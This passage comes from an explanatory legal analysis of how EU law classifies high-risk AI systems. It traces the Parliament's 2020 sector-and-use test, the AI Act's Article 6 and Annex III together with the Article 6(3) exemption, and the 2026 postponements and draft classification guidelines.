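Paragraph 14 says plainly that sector and use are cumulative. Article 14(1), the rule that would have had legal force, does not. It calls for a risk assessment "based on objective criteria such as" use, sector and severity. "Such as" suggests that the authority may consider other criteria too, and nothing in the sentence requires every criterion to point the same way. The two versions differ as follows:

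> Paragraph 14 with the annex: high-risk = listed sector AND listed use AND significant risk
>
> Article 14(1) alone: high-risk = significant risk, judged by use, sector, severity and possibly other criteria

An AI system that targets voters on a social network, for example, is not high-risk under the cumulative version, because its sector is not listed. Under Article 14(1) alone, an authority could classify it as high-risk if it decided that the possible harm to an election outweighed the sector's absence from the list.

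The cumulative version has the better support. Under Article 14(2), the authorities must apply the criteria together with the "exhaustive and cumulative list" in the annex, and an authority could not go beyond an exhaustive list. The open criteria would still help an authority decide whether a listed use in a listed sector carries a significant risk. But the draft is poorly worded, because a "cumulative list" could mean a list of cumulative conditions or just as well one that grows over time. The point is stated clearly only in paragraph 14 of the resolution, which would not have become part of the regulation. If the Commission had copied the draft unchanged, a developer could have argued for the narrow version and a consumer group for the wide one.

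### A hospital that recruits with AI

Even if both criteria are necessary, the annex does not explain how to combine the lists. Any listed use might count in any listed sector, or each use might count only in the sector it naturally belongs to.

Suppose a hospital uses AI to rank applicants for nursing jobs. Healthcare is a listed sector and recruitment is a listed use, so the system meets both criteria if any listed use can be paired with any listed sector. If a use counts only in the sector it naturally belongs to, the system falls outside the high-risk category, because recruitment belongs with employment and the hospital is in healthcare. A rejected nurse, however, suffers the same loss as anyone rejected by an employment agency.

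Whether this problem can be avoided depends on what "employment" means. Unlike healthcare or transport, employment occurs in every industry. If the sector means the relationship between employers and workers, it includes any organisation that hires someone, but if it means the business of placing people in jobs, it covers little beyond agencies. The table compares the hospital with a retail firm that uses the same program.

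| Meaning of "employment" | How the lists combine | Hospital | Retail firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hiring by any employer | Freely or in natural pairs | Both criteria met | Both criteria met |
| Job placement businesses | Freely | Both criteria met | Sector criterion not met |
| Job placement businesses | In natural pairs | Not met as a pair | Sector criterion not met |

The broad meaning gives the most sensible results. It fits the draft's recital 11, where the European Parliament cited violations of workers' rights as an example of severe harm, and it keeps the protection that the White Paper's exception had given job applicants. But it makes the sector criterion redundant for recruitment, because all recruitment falls within employment. The same is true of several other entries, since it is hard to imagine grading students outside education or medical treatment outside healthcare.

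Once the uses are written out, the sector list excludes a use only when it occurs outside its usual sector. For example, an online shop that lends to its customers escapes a rule that binds banks, unless "finance" covers anyone who grants a loan. The European Banking Federation had complained about this unequal treatment. The Parliament had made the test easier to apply but had not answered the objection that a sector list leaves gaps.

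### A different definition on the same day

Also on 20 October, the Parliament adopted a resolution on compensation for harm caused by AI. The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) defines a high-risk system as one whose autonomous operation has a significant potential to harm people "in a manner that is random and goes beyond what can reasonably be expected". This is close to the definition that Voss, the rapporteur on liability, had proposed with Halicki for the ethics resolution.

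The significance of the potential harm depends on how severe and likely it is and on how the system is used. The sector and the nature of its activities "must also be taken into account", but the resolution does not require a system to meet both a sector condition and a use condition. The procedure also differs, because the European Parliament wanted the Commission, rather than national authorities, to assess the systems, list all the high-risk ones in an annex and review that annex at least every six months.

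The liability resolution defined high-risk systems separately because it proposed strict liability for them. Under strict liability, the operator, who controls and benefits from the system, has to pay for the harm even without being at fault. The European Parliament compared the operator to the owner of a car. Strict liability is most useful when a machine acts on its own and the victim would struggle to prove that anybody made a mistake, so autonomy and unpredictability are sensible criteria. They matter less for the ethics regulation, which was also meant to prevent discrimination, because a predictable system can discriminate too.

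The two definitions would therefore have classified some systems differently. A recruitment program that consistently marks down women and leaves the final decision to a manager is not autonomous, and its effects are not random. It would probably not have been high-risk under the liability resolution, although recruitment is the first use in the ethics annex. An autonomous cleaning robot in a supermarket could have been high-risk under the liability resolution if it was heavy enough to injure customers, but the ethics annex lists neither retail nor cleaning. A company would have needed a separate assessment under each definition, from a different assessor.

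## The AI Act's replacement of the test, 2021 to 2026

In early October 2020 the European Council, which brings together the EU's heads of state and government, asked the Commission for a clear, objective definition of high-risk AI. The Parliament adopted its version of the sector-and-use test later that month. In April 2021 the Commission published its draft of the AI Act, the *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. Under the draft, a system would be high-risk if it belonged to certain regulated products or if its use appeared on a list, rather than under the Parliament's test or the Commission's own earlier one.

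### Why the Commission dropped the sector criterion

The Commission gave its reason in a footnote to the impact assessment that accompanied the proposal. It had considered using broad sectors as an additional criterion, as in the White Paper and the Parliament's resolution, but called them "not really helpful" for identifying specific high-risk uses. An application may be low-risk in a high-risk sector, such as document management in the justice system, or high-risk in a sector classified as low-risk.

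Only the second half of this argument counts against the old test, because the use criterion would already have filtered out harmless document management. That second half repeats the main objection of 2020. Renda and colleagues, whose study supported the impact assessment, likewise concluded that AI's risks depend heavily on context and specific use.

The Commission rejected two other ways of drawing the boundary. One was a separate law for each risky application or sector. Such laws might have defined AI differently and imposed inconsistent duties on the same system. The other was to set general criteria and have each provider (the developer or seller of a system) assess its own risk. The Commission acknowledged that this might catch dangerous uses it had missed, but firms would have had to pay to find out whether the law applied to them. A list of uses kept some of the predictability of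 a sector list, but a company that knows its sector may still have to interpret the description of a use.

### How the Commission chose the uses

The Commission started with 132 AI use cases from a draft technical report by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. It also considered uses from the Parliament's resolution, the public consultation and other sources. It then judged how likely and how severe the harm from each use was, with the help of ten criteria:

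- how widely people use such systems, and whether they have already caused harm or serious concern;
- how bad the harm is, how many people it can affect, and whether one system can cause several kinds of harm;
- how far people depend on the outcome, for instance because they cannot opt out, and how vulnerable they are;
- whether the outcome is reversible, whether effective legal remedies exist, and whether EU law already deals with the risk.

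The question about opting out carries over the White Paper's marker about effects that people cannot reasonably avoid. The last criterion was new, and it could keep a dangerous use off the list if another law already covered that use.

The proposal's Annex III contained 21 uses in eight areas. This count doesn't show what share of the candidate uses passed, because the pool also drew on other sources and one entry in the annex can cover several use cases. The Commission chose the uses largely by judgement because, as it admitted, there were few mechanisms for monitoring AI and so little robust evidence of harm.

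The result overlapped with the Parliament's list of 2020, and the Commission explained most of the differences. It left out algorithmic trading because financial law already regulated it in detail, and military AI because defence was outside the scope of the proposal. It expected other planned laws to deal with elections. It found existing law sufficient and the evidence of harm too limited for brokering, taxation and emissions control. The Parliament and the Council later overruled it on elections, and the final Annex III includes systems intended to influence how people vote.

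### The rule in the AI Act

The Act became law in 2024 and entered into force on 1 August of that year. Article 6 provides two routes into the high-risk category:

> high-risk = (regulated product or its safety component AND third-party assessment) OR (Annex III use AND NOT exempt)

Under the first route, in Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a product covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices, or a safety component of such a product. The product must also require a third-party conformity assessment. EU law generally requires outside assessment for the more dangerous products, so the Commission relied on a judgement already made in product law.

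Article 6(2) contains the second route, which covers the uses in Annex III. The text of the annex, which is available in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, groups them under eight areas:

1. biometrics, so far as the law permits its use;
2. critical infrastructure;
3. education and vocational training;
4. employment, management of workers and access to self-employment;
5. essential private and public services and benefits;
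6. law enforcement;
7. migration, asylum and border control;
8. the administration of justice and democratic processes.

Although several of these headings resemble the sectors in the Parliament's annex, the description of each use now determines the classification. A hospital that recruits with AI was a doubtful case in the Parliament's version, but the employer's industry is now irrelevant.

The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first yearly review of Annex III, distinguishes four categories under the Act: prohibited practices, high-risk systems, systems with transparency duties, and systems with minimal or no risk. These categories partly answer the "all or nothing" objection, though the transparency duties are much lighter than the safeguards the EDPS proposed for all AI.

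### The exemption in Article 6(3)

Under the 2021 proposal, every system with a listed use was high-risk. Like the White Paper's exception for recruitment, this rule could cover software that did only a trivial part of the task. Over the next two years, the legislators looked for a way to exempt such software.

In November 2021 the Council of the EU (2021) rewrote the whole of Article 6 to clarify its logic and updated Annex III, for example by adding digital infrastructure. In December 2022 the Council proposed to exempt systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision and therefore unlikely to cause significant risk. In June 2023 the Parliament proposed that a listed system should be high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm. A provider that thought its system posed no such risk would have had to notify a national authority, which would have had three months to respond.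 The compromise of December 2023 replaced this notification with a self-assessment based on four conditions.

The Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems*, a guide by Germany's network regulator, sets out the conditions. A system with a listed use can escape the high-risk category if it does one of the following (the examples come from recital 53 of the Act):

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories.
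- It improves the result of a finished human activity, for instance the wording of a text that someone has already drafted.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review. It might check whether a teacher has departed from a usual grading pattern.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as translating documents.

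A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of these conditions. The GDPR defines profiling as the automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work or their economic situation.

More than a hundred civil society organisations asked the legislators in September 2023 to delete the exemption and return to the Commission's text. They objected that a company with a commercial interest in avoiding the duties would decide whether they applied to it. The Parliament's legal service warned that the exemption would create legal uncertainty. The Commission had given the same reason in 2021 for not leaving the whole classification to providers. The final exemption is narrower than the option the Commission rejected, because providers assess themselves only within a fixed list of uses and against stated conditions.

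A provider that relies on the exemption must document its assessment before marketing the system and register the system in an EU database. An authority can request the assessment and reclassify the system, but any such review happens after the system has reached the market. The Parliament's 2020 version would have required an authority's decision in advance.

The condition about preparatory tasks is the easiest to interpret too broadly. Suppose an AI system summarises an asylum seeker's file and leaves out a crucial fact. The official still makes the decision, but may never learn of the fact. The profiling rule prevents the exemption from covering most systems that score or rank people, but a system can summarise a file without profiling anyone. *Assessing high risk AI* (2025), a report by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, identifies asylum as an area where AI can profoundly affect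 people's rights, and draws attention to how certain provisions of the Act may be interpreted.

### The four cases under the Act

- **Appointment scheduling in a hospital** is not high-risk if the system only fills free slots, but it can be if the system decides the priority of emergency patients.
- **A diagnostic tool** is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it is a medical device that requires a third-party assessment, as most diagnostic software does.
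- **CV screening in a retail firm** is high-risk under Annex III, and a program that evaluates applicants cannot use the exemption because it profiles them.
- **Credit scoring by a bank** is high-risk under Annex III if it concerns individuals, and so is the same scoring by an online shop.

The first three outcomes match those of the White Paper, which had left open whether credit scoring was high-risk. The European Commission's web overview of the law, *AI Act*, now gives CV sorting and credit scoring as examples of high-risk uses.

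### What survives of the old test

The White Paper's exception became the model for the new rule. The exception's two main examples, recruitment and remote biometric identification, are now ordinary entries in a list that applies across sectors, apart from the biometric practices that the Act bans.

The combination of a sector-like condition and a risk condition survives in Article 7, which lets the Commission add uses to Annex III by delegated act. As the European Commission explains, a new use must meet both of these conditions:

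> new Annex III use = intended for one of the eight areas AND at least as risky as the uses already listed

This has the same cumulative structure as the 2020 test, but the Commission has to apply it when amending the list, and firms never do. It also has the same weakness, because the Commission cannot use a delegated act to add a seriously harmful use that lies outside the eight areas. The Parliament and the Council have to change the law instead. The Commission had already suggested, in the impact assessment footnote that rejected broad sectors, that more specific fields could limit later changes to the list.

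Article 6(3) keeps the use criterion, since someone must still judge what a particular system does and how much it matters. But a system with a listed use is now high-risk by default, unless its provider can justify an exemption.

### Criticism of the list

In a joint opinion on the proposal in June 2021, the EDPS and the European Data Protection Board said an exhaustive list might have a "black-and-white effect" and miss very risky situations, which would undermine the risk-based approach. They named insurance premiums, assessments of medical treatments and health research as omissions. The legislators met part of this criticism by adding risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. The Commission's more general answer was that it could update the list.

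A list can also be hard to apply. In 2023 the German initiative appliedAI tried to classify 106 AI systems used in business under the draft Act. It found 18% high-risk and 42% low-risk, and could not clearly classify the remaining 40%. The high-risk share could therefore have been between 18% and 58%, whereas the Commission had expected 5% to 15% of all AI applications to be high-risk. The sample was not representative of the market, and the legislators had not yet agreed on the four conditions for the exemption, so the percentages do not show how many systems are high-risk under the current law. But the number of unclear cases casts doubt on the idea that a firm could classify its system just by checking the list.

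The Commission reviewed the list again in summer 2025 through a consultation that drew 547 responses. About a fifth of respondents suggested new uses, broader entries or new areas. The Commission reported that a substantial number considered the list adequate, but it included everyone who had not commented on the question in that group. Many member states also saw no need for changes, mostly because they thought it was too early to judge rules that did not yet apply.

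The proposed additions show where Annex III may have gaps. Respondents pointed out that it does not clearly cover tenant screening or decisions about who can get a telephone or energy contract. It includes life and health insurance but not car or home insurance. One member state wanted to add decisions on driving and firearms licences. Several respondents and another member state worried about chatbots that offer emotional support without counting as medical devices. The European Commission agreed that most such chatbots do not fit any listed use, although the Act's bans could cover the most harmful ones.

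The Commission promised to monitor most of these uses and clarify some of them in guidelines. It found little evidence on licences. This caution protects firms from duties based only on public concern, but evidence of risk is hard to gather. In 2021 the Commission listed its first uses despite a shortage of evidence, which it attributed partly to poor monitoring. A new use must now be shown to pose a comparable risk, yet the monitoring duties for high-risk systems still do not apply. The Commission consulted an OECD database with 3,791 reported incidents from January 2024 to May 2025, but the database relies mostly on media coverage, and its summaries are often too short to classify incidents precisely. It is also unlikely to include cases such as a rejected tenant who never learns that an algorithm was involved.

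The Commission's yearly reviews cover the uses in Annex III. It does not have to review the eight areas themselves until August 2028.

### The changes of 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The legislators cited the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. The postponement also covers Article 6, so as of December 2026 the rules on high-risk classification do not yet apply to any system.

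Some systems will be exempt from the new duties for longer. If a provider has lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting the duties until it significantly changes the design. In 2028, a retailer could therefore still buy an old CV screening program that does not meet them. Frequent redesigns may limit this advantage, but the rule also gives providers a reason to avoid significant changes. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

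The amendment left Annex III, Article 6(2) and the exemption in Article 6(3) unchanged, but narrowed the product route. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes unrelated to safety is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, software that shortens waiting times for a lift would not normally be a safety component, but it would be if a malfunction could injure passengers. A product also no longer meets the second condition of Article 6(1) if it needs a third-party assessment solely because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

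The European Union chose a "sectoral approach" for machinery. AI safety components in machines can still be high-risk under Article 6(1), but most of the duties that apply to them will come from the EU's machinery law, to which the Commission must add equivalent requirements by August 2028. The sector matters again, but only for deciding which law contains the duties. The impact assessment had warned that different sectoral laws could become inconsistent, and the legislators tried to prevent this by requiring the same level of protection.

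Providers must also still register exempted systems. In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing this requirement, but the Parliament and the Council kept it and shortened the form. Providers must state which condition for exemption they rely on, but they no longer have to summarise their reasons or list the countries where they offer the system. The public will therefore have less information for questioning an exemption, although authorities can still request the full assessment.

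The European Commission was supposed to issue guidelines on classification by February 2026. In May it published a draft with practical examples, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide by the compliance software company Secure Privacy, the consultation on the draft ran until 23 July, and the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The general part of the draft, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), says that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy still expects authorities to start from the Commission's reading, and advises a provider that departs from it to document its reasons.
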